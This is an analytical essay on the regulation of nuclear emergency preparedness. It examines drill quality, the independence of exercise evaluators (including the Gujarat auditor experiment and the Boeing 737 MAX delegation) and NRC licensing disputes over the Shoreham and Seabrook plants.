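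Hospital patients suffered most from the evacuation. About 850 people were in the seven hospitals within 20 kilometres, and the Diet's commission counted at least 60 deaths among patients and nursing-home residents by the end of March. On 14 March, buses collected about 130 people, many of them bedridden, from Futaba Hospital and an associated nursing home. The buses had to go around the evacuated area, and the journey of more than 200 kilometres took about ten hours. Several passengers died on the bus or soon afterwards. They died because nobody had arranged suitable vehicles, medical care during the journey and a hospital ready to receive them, not because of radiation.

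The Diet's commission judged that the earlier drills were largely a formality. They had not prepared people for a severe accident combined with a natural disaster. A drill in which the centre lost its power and telephones could have exposed much of what went wrong there. A telephone exercise might have been enough for the hospitals, if someone had asked each one where its patients would go that night and who would drive them.

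Parts of the off-site response worked. Tens of thousands of people left the 20-kilometre zone, most of them before the largest releases, and no member of the public is known to have died from acute radiation exposure. Nobody can say how much the drills contributed. The clearer lesson is about which scenarios to rehearse, and the American rules only partly reflect it. Appendix E requires a simulated attack on the plant in each eight-year exercise cycle, but its list of required scenarios does not include an earthquake or storm that also knocks out the county's roads and telephones.

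### Signs of a weak exercise

The table gives some warning signs for a reader who has only the exercise report and supporting documents.

| Sign | What it can hide | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knew the date | Empty night shifts, absent deputies, unanswered calls | Whether anyone has tested the call-out at night without notice |
| The scenario was familiar | Players who remember the answers | The accident, weather and sequence used in the last few exercises |
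| People described important steps instead of doing them | Missing drivers, vehicles or hospital beds | The extent-of-play agreement |
| Controllers or colleagues prompted the players | Staff who could not have managed alone | Whether the evaluators recorded the help |
| Nobody retested a failure | A fault that exists in the plan's next version too | The date of the retest, and whether it used a new scenario |

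An exercise that shows only one of these signs can still have value. Hundreds of people from different organisations cannot all leave their work without notice, so a full-participation exercise nearly always has a known date. The regulator can compensate by telephoning the duty officers at three in the morning some weeks before or after it. Steps must be simulated when the real ones would endanger patients, but the operator or county can still show signed agreements with hospitals and ambulance companies. An evaluator can then ring the ambulance companies to ask how many vehicles they could send that day.

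A missing retest is harder to excuse, because the evaluators have already found a fault and told the people responsible, and repeating the failed step usually costs far less than the original exercise. If the file contains only a promise of further training, the latest evidence is still that this part of the response failed.

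## Choosing who checks, and keeping them independent

An evaluator who grades an emergency exercise may depend on the operator for a salary, the next contract or permission to enter the site. Any of these is a reason to be lenient, and someone who has only the report cannot easily tell whether a good grade reflects a good response or a lenient evaluator. A regulator must therefore decide who appoints the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see and who reads the result. The table compares four American arrangements.

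| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can see | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA, for readiness outside a nuclear plant | The federal government | Operators, through fees set by regulation | State and local plans, and joint exercises | The NRC, the state and the public |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The operators collectively | The operators, through membership dues | Almost everything in the plant, including staff at work | The company and, with restrictions, the NRC |
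| A hired safety auditor | The operator | The operator | Records, staff and a sample of facilities | The operator and, offshore, the regulator |
| Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator | Boeing, at the time of the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing's design and test work | The regulator and Boeing's managers |

Operators pay for the checks in all four cases, but the cases differ in whether an operator who dislikes the findings can pay less or hire someone else. A nuclear operator cannot withhold FEMA's fee or hire a different agency.

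### A second public agency

In December 1979 President Carter gave FEMA the lead in planning for nuclear emergencies outside the plant. The *Memorandum of Understanding Between Federal Emergency Management Agency and Nuclear Regulatory Commission* leaves the review of the operator's readiness and the licensing decision to the NRC. The NRC may also review off-site readiness itself if FEMA cannot deliver a finding in reasonable time.

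After an exercise, FEMA can conclude that there is reasonable assurance, that the authorities must correct deficiencies, or that it is undecided, in which case it must give a schedule for reaching a decision. The third option is worth copying, because an evaluator who can only pass or fail an applicant will be tempted to pass a doubtful one. FEMA must also discuss a serious fault with the NRC within a day or two and officially notify the state within 10 days of the exercise, which leaves little time for anyone to bargain over the wording.

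If one agency checked only inside the plant fence and the other only outside it, the handover between operator and county could go unexamined. The two agencies therefore review exercise scenarios and watch the exercises together, and the NRC may take enforcement action against an operator whose scenario does not adequately cover both sides.

FEMA's independence has limits. It trains state and local officials and helps them develop their plans, and then grades the result. NRC staff sit on the regional committees that help with both tasks. The help probably improves the plans, but an official who spent a year helping a county write its plan is a poor choice to judge it. An agency with both duties can at least give them to different people.

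The arrangement also favours the agencies in a licensing hearing. FEMA's witnesses appear as part of the NRC staff's case, but FEMA is not formally a party, so opponents cannot use the usual legal procedures to obtain its documents. It does answer informal requests as its resources allow.

A separate agency can also change its position under pressure. In 1987 FEMA told the Seabrook licensing board that it could not find the plans adequate for summer crowds on the nearby beaches. It reversed that position in 1988, and critics in Congress accused the NRC of pressuring it. Both positions were on the public record, so outsiders could see the change, whatever its cause.

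FEMA can also start a review without an application. If a hurricane or earthquake wrecks roads and communications around a plant, FEMA may reassess whether local authorities could still respond, and the NRC considers the findings before letting the reactor restart.

### A reactor committee with a narrower remit

The NRC also gets outside judgement from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act in 1957. The November 2026 rule that excludes off-site preparedness from the committee's reviews also reduces its power to choose its own subjects. According to The Vanguard USA, the committee would lose its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC would no longer have to send it applications for licence renewal, though the commissioners could still ask it for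 a particular study.

The change follows a May 2025 executive order that required the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum the law allows. In *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a press release carried by Newsroom America, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the reform "focuses that expertise where it matters most", on novel and safety-significant issues. The NRC considers the rule uncontroversial and set a deadline of 17 December 2026 for adverse comments.

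There is a fair case for leaving evacuation out, because the committee's members are mostly reactor specialists and FEMA already judges off-site plans. Still, FEMA and NRC agreed in their memorandum that FEMA would supply expert witnesses to the committee, so they evidently once expected it to take an interest in FEMA's findings.

The exclusion matters most for small reactors. If the planning zone ends at the site fence, the NRC doesn't need a finding from FEMA either, so no outside body must check whether a neighboring town needs a plan. A drafter could close this gap by requiring an outside review of any application that would remove off-site planning.

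### Review by other operators

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and every operator of a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each site. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

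Peer reviewers know where to look because they run the same kind of control room. Staff may also speak more freely when their comments will not be made public. The companies have a reason to want strict reviews, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. For most of INPO's history, few of them competed for the same customers. Companies competing for market share would have more reason to go easy on a friend or mark down a rival.

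INPO's grades are hard to use as evidence for a licence because they are confidential. Residents cannot read INPO's evaluations, although NRC staff may. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them.

Peer pressure also works slowly on a company that ignores it. INPO saw much of the problem at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania early and criticised the plant for years, without getting much change. The reactor stopped only in March 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left in 1988.

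After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. But in 2011 the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the Institute.

### Auditors the operator hires

Offshore operators in the United States must also run a safety management system, which includes emergency response and drills. Since 2015, an accredited outside firm has had to lead an audit of that system, normally every three years. The operator chooses and pays the firm. The audit leader must not be affiliated with the operator, but other team members can be the operator's employees. BSEE reviews the audit plan beforehand, can send its own staff along, and receives the report. These powers make the audit more credible, but not by much unless BSEE uses them.

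American chemical sites have audited their own compliance with the EPA's accident rules every three years since the 1990s. The EPA adopted a requirement for third-party audits in 2017, dropped it in 2019 and restored it in 2024. Under the 2024 rule, a site needs an outside audit after one reportable accident, or if the authorities order one because conditions at the site could lead to an accident. The rule sets criteria for the auditor's competence and independence, but the site still hires the auditor.

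In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026) proposes two alternatives. The agency could either abolish the audit requirement or limit it to sites with two accidents in five years, collect data on the audits and let the requirement expire after ten years. Either way, it would keep ordering outside audits in enforcement settlements, where it says they have brought clear benefits. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (August 2026), expected a final rule later that year. None appears to have been issued yet, so the 2024 requirement stands for now.

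The EPA's main argument for abolishing outside audits is that it has no data showing they improve compliance. But a general audit programme has never operated, so the agency could hardly have collected any. It withdrew the 2017 requirement before the compliance date, and sites do not have to meet the 2024 one until May 2027. Cost is not a strong reason to abolish the audits either. The EPA estimates that doing so would save $1.9 million to $7.5 million a year, at most about 3 percent of the whole proposal's savings.

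The agency has better reason to worry about the supply of qualified auditors, and about bad audits that send a site's safety staff chasing trivial recommendations. It also doubts that one accident is a good reason to order an audit, since 65 percent of the 801 sites with an accident between 2004 and 2013 had no other within ten years. But the remaining 35 percent did, while only about 6 percent of the roughly 12,000 sites under the programme had any reportable accident between 2014 and 2023. A site that has had one accident is therefore much more likely than average to have another. Some of that difference must come from size, because a big refinery has more equipment that can fail.

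Data from the two-accident alternative would be hard to interpret, because sites that have just had an unusually bad five years will tend to improve whether or not anyone audits them. The EPA would learn more if it randomly chose which eligible sites to audit and compared them with the rest.

### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. These employees can see designs and test results that an outside inspector might not think to ask for. Boeing chose the employees, about 1,500 of them, who worked in this programme while it was developing the 737 MAX. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

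Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers who reviewed its safety did not fully understand the change. A House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency.

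Full access to information was of limited use while the people who had it answered to Boeing's managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure.

Delegation was only part of the failure, because government staff who relied on Boeing for their facts could also be misled. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, though a jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.

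A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives and bars managers from interfering with them. The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in the other weeks. If Boeing finds fewer faults than the FAA inspectors do in similar aircraft, the FAA has an early sign that Boeing's checks are too lenient.

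### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep hired auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's high court had ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors because government inspections were not working. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the regulator a report.

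The court had barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

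The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules for two years. They made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random
- they paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit
- engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks
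- in the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate earned 35,000

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these plants to see how accurate the ordinary system was.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, but 59 percent of the rechecked readings were above it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the rechecks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

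Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's practice of using severe penalties mostly for extreme violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to clean up when audit reports were honest. The regulator warned the plant of closure or ordered its power disconnected in more than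 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. Two years is too short to tell whether auditors and the people who recheck them would eventually collude. About 30 percent of plants filed no report in a given year under either system, so better auditing did not stop plants from avoiding the audit.

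The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The evidence for a separate effect is strongest for the bonus, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Random assignment and pooled payment probably depend on each other. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a pooled fund paid the fee.

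### Pollution readings and judgements of readiness

A second team can check an auditor's soot measurements by measuring the same chimney ten days later. If the auditor's readings are repeatedly much more favourable to the plant, someone is probably cheating. Cheating is harder to detect in the evaluation of an emergency exercise, because the exercise happens only once and two honest evaluators who watch the same official hesitate over an evacuation may disagree about whether the official was cautious or confused.

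Some evidence of readiness can be rechecked, as a pollution reading can. A second checker can call the duty officer again, recount the skimmers, retest the siren, or use recordings to time a notification. The Gujarat method carries over well to these facts, which cover much of what an operator claims about its resources. The auditors in Gujarat were mostly inventing or distorting facts, and an inspector could likewise report a number of boats without counting them.

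For matters of judgement, a regulator can have two evaluators grade the exercise separately before they compare notes. One disagreement means little, but if an evaluator is more generous than colleagues in exercise after exercise, the regulator has a reason to look more closely. Using the Gujarat bonus here would be a mistake, because paying evaluators to agree with a second grader encourages them to guess what that person will write. An evaluator who alone notices a serious flaw would also lose money for reporting it.

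The Gujarat scheme was also larger, with dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, enough to make random assignment practical. If a regulator has only four operators and three qualified evaluators, they will all know one another. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

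Their experiment compared two ways of organising outside audits, so it also does not answer the EPA's question about chemical sites, which is whether outsiders do better than a site's own staff. But it suggests that an outside auditor whom the site picks and pays may add little.

### The case for private assurance

Governments use private checkers largely because they lack staff. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking back all delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The NRC is losing experienced staff. Specialist firms can pay higher salaries than a government agency can, move experts between countries and hire more people when applications surge. A regulator that waits two years to recruit a specialist may delay a safe project or approve it without understanding it.

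Public checkers also fail. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) approved BP's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses, which don't live there, among the local wildlife. Gujarat turned to private auditors because a court was dissatisfied with the state's own inspectors. A government agency can be short of money or under orders to speed up approvals, so a useful comparison should compare private auditors with public agencies as they actually operate.

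The objections are strongest where the operator controls the auditor's income. If a regulator hands over all the practical work, its staff also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the auditors' reports. The regulator needs enough staff to carry out some evaluations from start to finish, both to check the private firms and to maintain its own skills.

The Gujarat experiment offers a way to keep the advantages of private auditors. Private firms did the audits both before and during the experiment, which changed who assigned them, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work. A regulator short of staff can make the same changes without hiring hundreds of evaluators.

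### Rules for a drafter

The regulator, or another body the operator does not control, should appoint the evaluator from a list of qualified people. The operator may object to a real conflict of interest, such as an evaluator who works for a competitor, but should have to give its reason in writing. Nobody who helped write the plan or train the responders should serve as an evaluator.

Operators can fund evaluations through a levy. The fee has to cover an honest evaluation, and the evaluator must receive it whatever the result. If a proper evaluation takes 400 hours and the fee pays for 200, the regulator should expect the evaluation to be incomplete. The Gujarat study does not show how a levy would work in practice, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves.

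How many rechecks a regulator needs depends on how many reports each evaluator files. If someone rechecks a randomly chosen share q of reports, an evaluator who falsifies n of them faces this chance of at least one recheck:

chance of a recheck = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At the Gujarat rate of 20 percent, an evaluator who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked, but one who falsifies a single report has only a 20 percent chance. In an industry with a few operators that each hold an exercise every two years, sampling deters hardly anyone, so the regulator should recheck the main facts in every report.

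Rotating evaluators is easy to require but is a weak safeguard by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports, because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Changing evaluators too often also loses their knowledge of a complicated site. A regulator could replace the lead evaluator after every second exercise and keep one experienced member of the team.

The evaluator's access matters as much as how the evaluator is appointed. The evaluator should be able to arrive unannounced, interview staff without their managers present, and read original logs instead of summaries. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the visit. The license condition should also let the evaluator report directly to the regulator, and the operator should receive the report at the same time. If the operator sees a draft first, the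 regulator should receive that draft too, along with any changes the operator asked for.

Publication lets residents and other experts challenge a lenient report. The published version should contain the grades, measured times, failures and the dates for correcting them, but can leave out names and details that would help an attacker. Publication may make staff more guarded. An operator can still invite a confidential INPO-style peer review to help it improve, but a regulator should not accept a confidential grade as proof that the operator has met a public licence condition.

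Evaluators should lose their place on the list for a false or reckless report, and in serious cases pay damages. They should not be liable for every honest judgement that later proves wrong, because that would lead them to fill their reports with qualifications and drive the best of them to other work. Gujarat could already strike auditors off, but they had little reason to fear this while nobody remeasured what they reported.

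## Ruling on the evidence, and what follows a failure

An exercise report nearly always lists some faults, and someone has to decide whether the plant may run despite them. For an American reactor in the 1980s, a licensing board of three administrative judges ruled first. An appeal board could overturn that ruling, and the NRC's commissioners had final authority within the agency.

### What "reasonable assurance" asks

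The NRC must find that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken". Opponents of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire thought "adequate" should mean effective. Large crowds visit the beaches near the plant on summer weekends, where few buildings offer much shelter and a full evacuation could take a long time. Massachusetts offered four expert witnesses to estimate the radiation doses that beachgoers might receive in particular accidents. The opponents argued that the plant should not have a licence if no feasible plan could protect the beachgoers.

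The licensing board refused to hear the witnesses, and in March 1990 the commissioners agreed. They ruled that a plan is adequate if it meets the sixteen planning standards and people can carry it out. It does not have to prevent a set amount of radiation exposure or clear the area within a set time. They reasoned that the standards came out of studies of many possible accidents, so a hearing did not need to examine particular accidents in particular weather. Judge Buckley (1991), in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, upheld this reading for the D.C. Circuit, though he allowed that the opponents' reading was "perhaps even desirable as a matter of policy".

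So even in the overall finding, nobody has to decide whether the operator's estimate of the evacuation time is too long.

The NRC had practical reasons for this. Opponents can always describe a worse accident and the company a milder one, and a plan that suits one accident may be poor for the other. The board also examined the substance of the plan, including why New Hampshire preferred evacuation to sheltering at the beaches, and whether there were shelters and buses for the estimated 2 percent of visitors without their own transport.

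The commissioners compared emergency plans to the lifeboats on a liner, which are essential but rarely needed. The comparison also supports the opponents at Seabrook, who wanted a check roughly like a ship inspector's count of lifeboat seats against passengers. They could have asked the NRC to waive the ordinary rule and impose stricter requirements on this site, but they never did. A drafter who wants "adequate" to require a particular result has to write that result into the condition, and should apply the condition before construction, because later changes to the plan can't change how close the plant is to the beach.

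The board presumes that FEMA's findings are correct until someone challenges them with evidence. It then weighs FEMA's testimony along with everyone else's.

### When a fault blocks the licence

In 1986 the commissioners limited disputes over exercise results to "fundamental flaws", meaning deficiencies that preclude a finding of reasonable assurance. The Long Island Lighting Company, which built the Shoreham plant east of New York City, argued for a narrower definition, under which a flaw was fundamental only if it would have substantially affected public safety in a real emergency, occurred throughout the response, and could not readily be corrected by training or new equipment.

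The licensing board accepted the parts about safety and extent but rejected the part about remedies. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision* (1988), the judges reasoned that the difficulty of a remedy affects only how much work the company has left. The public lacks protection until the company has done that work, whether the remedy is a new plan or a month of training.

That seems right. Under the company's definition, an applicant could have failed most of an exercise, promised more training and still received a licence.

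The requirement that a flaw be pervasive is harder to apply. A missed telephone call is a lapse unless it is one of a dozen in the same exercise, which would suggest that the staff cannot communicate. But a single bad decision, such as sending evacuees into the path of the plume, could defeat the response. The board accepted that one failure might amount to a fundamental flaw, but found none that serious at Shoreham.

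### Shoreham: the refusal and the failed exercise

On 17 February 1983 the government of Suffolk County, where the plant stands, decided not to take part in off-site planning, according to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision. The county legislature had voted 15 to 1 that residents could not be safely evacuated. Anyone leaving Long Island by road has to go west through New York City. The planning zone reached about 10 miles, so its residents would not have had to leave the island, but frightened people farther out might have filled the same roads. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, told state officials not to approve any plan the company wrote.

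The company responded to government opposition by writing the off-site emergency plan itself and setting up its own response organisation, staffed by employees and contractors. No reactor applicant had previously taken over off-site planning for this reason.

Because the hold point for off-site readiness is at 5 percent power, the company could still get a low-power licence. New York asked the D.C. Circuit to block that licence, arguing that the NRC should first study the environmental consequences of starting a plant that might never get a full licence. The court refused on 3 July 1985, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985), and the company received the licence that month. The Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987) reports that the same court dismissed the underlying challenge as moot in March 1987 because the low-power testing had already taken place.

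Running a reactor at low power is safe enough for the neighbours, but it makes the reactor radioactive. By June 1987 Shoreham had produced about as much energy as two days at full power, according to Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff. Dismantling it later cost $186 million, partly because the plant was contaminated. The company could have tested much of the plant without starting a chain reaction. A regulator that allows limited operation before settling a serious doubt about the site should take the cost of contamination into account.

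The off-site exercise took place on 13 February 1986. Three days earlier, a federal court had struck down a Suffolk County law that made it a crime to simulate the roles of county officials in such a test without the legislature's approval, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). More than 1,000 of the company's responders took part. Because the state and county would not take part, FEMA decided in advance that it could give no overall finding.

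In December 1987 the licensing board ruled that the exercise had tested too little of the plans to satisfy the NRC's rule. On 1 February 1988, after hearing 34 witnesses, it ruled on what the exercise had shown.

| What happened | How the board treated it |
|---|---|
| A coordinator in the operations centre did not tell superiors or colleagues about two blocked roads, and passed incomplete details to the field | Fundamental flaw in communications |
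| The news centre could not give reporters timely information, and some broadcast messages contained conflicting advice | Fundamental flaw in communications |
| Many traffic posts had no staff until well after congestion would have begun | Fundamental flaw |
| Bus drivers and traffic guides lacked basic knowledge of their jobs | Fundamental flaw in training |
| Road crews responded late | Not a fundamental flaw alone, but part of the evidence against the training |
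| Two drivers sent to warn people near failed sirens took 70 and 78 minutes; a third had covered half the area after 90 | Not among the flaws in the board's summary; FEMA recommended an improvement |

FEMA made no overall finding, but its witnesses testified that one would have been negative. The opponents argued that the NRC could not make its own finding without one from FEMA. The board left that question open because the flaws already blocked the licence.

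The company pointed to four drills later in 1986 in which its staff appeared to do better. The board gave these little weight because only the company's own contractors had evaluated them, and even they had reported continuing communication problems. The board wanted FEMA to grade a repeat of the parts that had failed. The NRC's staff, who took part in the case separately from the board, also doubted that the training was intensive enough. The organisation held drills every quarter, but it was so large that each person trained only once a year, and few of them dealt with emergencies in their ordinary jobs, as police officers do.

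The three judges disagreed about one cause. Under the company's plan, field workers could communicate only with their superiors, not with one another. Two judges thought the exercise had shown that this arrangement was defective. Judge Frye replied that every breakdown had occurred inside the operations centre, and that the field workers coped once the messages reached them. If he was right, the company needed only to train the people in one building, rather than also rewrite the plan and let hundreds of people talk to each other by radio. To settle a dispute like that, an exercise report must record who knew what and when, as well as the outcome.

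### Shoreham: the settlement and the licence

The February 1988 ruling came 12 days before the exercise reached the two-year age limit, so the company would have needed a new exercise even if it had won. It held one from 7 to 9 June 1988. *Regional Assistance Committee (RAC) Review Comments* (Sable, 1988) lists the report, dated 2 September, in which FEMA's regional office assessed that exercise.

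On 23 September another licensing board approved a full-power licence. It accepted the company's argument that state and local officials would cooperate in a real accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*. The board also removed the state, the county and the town of Southampton from the dispute over the June exercise. In October an appeal board overturned their removal and cancelled the approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Nuclear Plant Gets New Setback in License Quest*. The commissioners then took up the case.

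On 28 February 1989 the company reached a settlement with New York, under which it would sell Shoreham to the state for $1 and recover much of its loss through a decade of rate increases. The commissioners still voted 4 to 0 on 20 April to grant the full-power licence, the first for an American plant based on a utility's own off-site plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The licence kept the company's options open in case its shareholders rejected the settlement. The NRC issued it the next day, relying on the September 1988 decision, so the main opponents appear never to have had a full hearing on the second exercise.

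The settlement went ahead. According to *Shoreham Nuclear Power Station License Transfer* (Taylor, 1992), it bound the company never to operate Shoreham. In June 1992 the NRC approved plans to dismantle the plant. The newspaper put Shoreham's cost at $5.5 billion and others put it nearer $6 billion, against an original estimate of $75 million. The plant never ran above 5 percent power or sold electricity commercially.

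The readiness condition gave the county and the state several years to oppose a finished plant, and the owner had settled by the time the NRC ruled against them. The NRC eventually found the condition met, so the condition did not legally prevent the plant from running. Emergency planning also explains little of the overrun, because the plant was already more than ten years late when the company finished building it in 1984.

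The staff draft that Beckjord circulated in 1990 listed Shoreham among the plants whose recent exercises had revealed no fundamental flaw. The staff presumably counted only exercises held after the commissioners defined that term in mid-1986, which would leave out Shoreham's failed exercise. Including it makes it much harder to argue that a regulator can safely license a plant before seeing its exercise results.

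### The 1987 rule on governments that refuse

Congress had anticipated part of the problem by allowing the NRC, from 1980, to license a plant on a state, local or utility plan that gave reasonable assurance of public safety. But most of the NRC's sixteen standards were written on the assumption that governments would take part. The commissioners addressed this in a 1986 ruling on Shoreham and made their answer a general rule in November 1987.

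The rule has the NRC assume that officials will do their best to protect the public in a real emergency, and lets it presume that they would generally follow the utility's plan. Opponents can rebut that presumption, for example by offering in good time an adequate and feasible government plan that officials would use instead. The NRC also changed its rule on emergency exercises so that an applicant no longer needs the participation of governments that refuse to take part.

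Massachusetts, New York and the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rule, but the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld it in September 1988. The court reasoned that a government's refusal to plan does not show what it would do in an accident, and that officials in an emergency would probably follow the only plan they had. The governments had not disputed that they would rather respond with a plan than improvise.

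The court's view of officials' motives is persuasive, since even a county executive who hates a plant will try to get people away from it in an accident. The presumption is weaker about skill, because officials who boycotted the planning have never practised the plan and may not have read it. The Union of Concerned Scientists also argued that the rule assumes governments have enough staff and equipment. The court did not read the rule that way, and it declined to rule on the NRC's later criteria for judging utility plans.

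The rule's example of a rebuttal, offering a feasible plan, would not have helped Suffolk County much, because a county that believes no plan can work cannot offer one without abandoning its position. The court noted that opponents could use other kinds of evidence, so such a county could still try to show that it lacked the people or roads to carry out the company's plan.

Executive Order 12657, which President Reagan signed in November 1988, provided for federal help where state or local governments declined to plan or take part, before or after a plant got its licence. FEMA was to help the company prepare and to arrange for federal agencies to fill the gaps in an actual response. It could substitute federal resources only as a last resort, after consulting the governor and local officials, and only as far as needed to make up for what those governments would not do.

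Federal help is most useful for work that starts hours or days into an accident, such as measuring contamination, testing milk and finding housing for evacuees. It is much less useful at the start, because if residents need to hear a warning within 45 minutes and traffic has to move soon afterwards, responders must already be nearby and know the roads. Unless FEMA stationed people around the plant, the company's staff or the unwilling local police would still have to handle the first hour.

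### Seabrook, licensed without Massachusetts

At Seabrook, New Hampshire wrote a plan for its part of the zone, but Massachusetts and its six towns within 10 miles declined to write one for theirs. The plant's owners wrote a plan for the Massachusetts side, and a full-participation exercise followed in June 1988.

The licensing board approved New Hampshire's plan in December 1988. On 7 November 1989 the appeal board sent four matters back for more work:

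- whether school staff who would help evacuate children needed to sign agreements
- whether a survey had correctly identified residents who needed special transport
- whether the estimated times for evacuating seriously ill patients were accurate
- how officials would shelter beach crowds in the rare cases where sheltering was better than leaving

Two days later the licensing board authorised full power anyway and promised to explain why the four matters could wait. Later that month it argued that none of them was significant enough to delay the licence. The commissioners agreed, and Seabrook got its licence on 15 March 1990, while appeals and some hearings continued. The court accepted this because the NRC's rule allows a licence when the deficiencies "are not significant for the plant in question".

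That rule is sensible in principle, because making a finished plant wait for every correction to a survey would cost far more than the correction was worth. But it suited some of these items poorly. An inaccurate list of people who need an ambulance affects few residents, but those few might die, as patients did during the Fukushima evacuation. The order of events was also bad, because if a board authorises the licence before explaining why the open faults are minor, outsiders will suspect that it chose the explanation to suit the result.

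The court was less satisfied with how the NRC had handled the exercise inside the plant. NRC inspectors had called the response adequate but listed five weaknesses in technical judgement. For instance, staff in two support centres did not question a reported release of more than 7,000 curies per second, although the simulated damage seemed far too slight to cause it. On 16 September 1988, opponents asked for a hearing. Twelve days later, after a follow-up inspection, NRC staff reported that the crew's actions had been acceptable. The appeal board then rejected the request, partly because it saw no fundamental flaw. The court found that explanation too "terse", as a later NRC paper notes, and sent the question back but let the plant keep running.

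The inspectors may have been right to change their minds. But a regulator that reclassifies a fault should publish what it learned between the two classifications, especially when the change removes an obstacle to the licence.

### A veto or a fictional response

The main argument for the 1987 rule is that a condition depending on other people's cooperation gives them a veto. A county could use it to stop a plant for reasons unrelated to evacuation, such as electricity prices or opposition to nuclear power. It could also wait until the company had spent billions, when its threat would be most effective. Companies would then hesitate to build even plants that everyone wanted at the time, because voters could later elect a council that refused to cooperate.

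The opponents could point to Shoreham's first exercise as evidence against the presumption. The company had mobilised 1,000 people, and they still could not get traffic guides to their posts in time. The presumption also removes the pressure to find out what unrehearsed local police could do. Once an exercise can go ahead without the people who refuse to take part, the record will contain no evidence of how they would perform, and the NRC relies on an assumption instead.

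Calling a refusal a veto can also obscure what the objection is. Suffolk County's case rested partly on a testable claim about roads and population. A regulator should answer such a claim on its merits even if it suspects the county has other motives.

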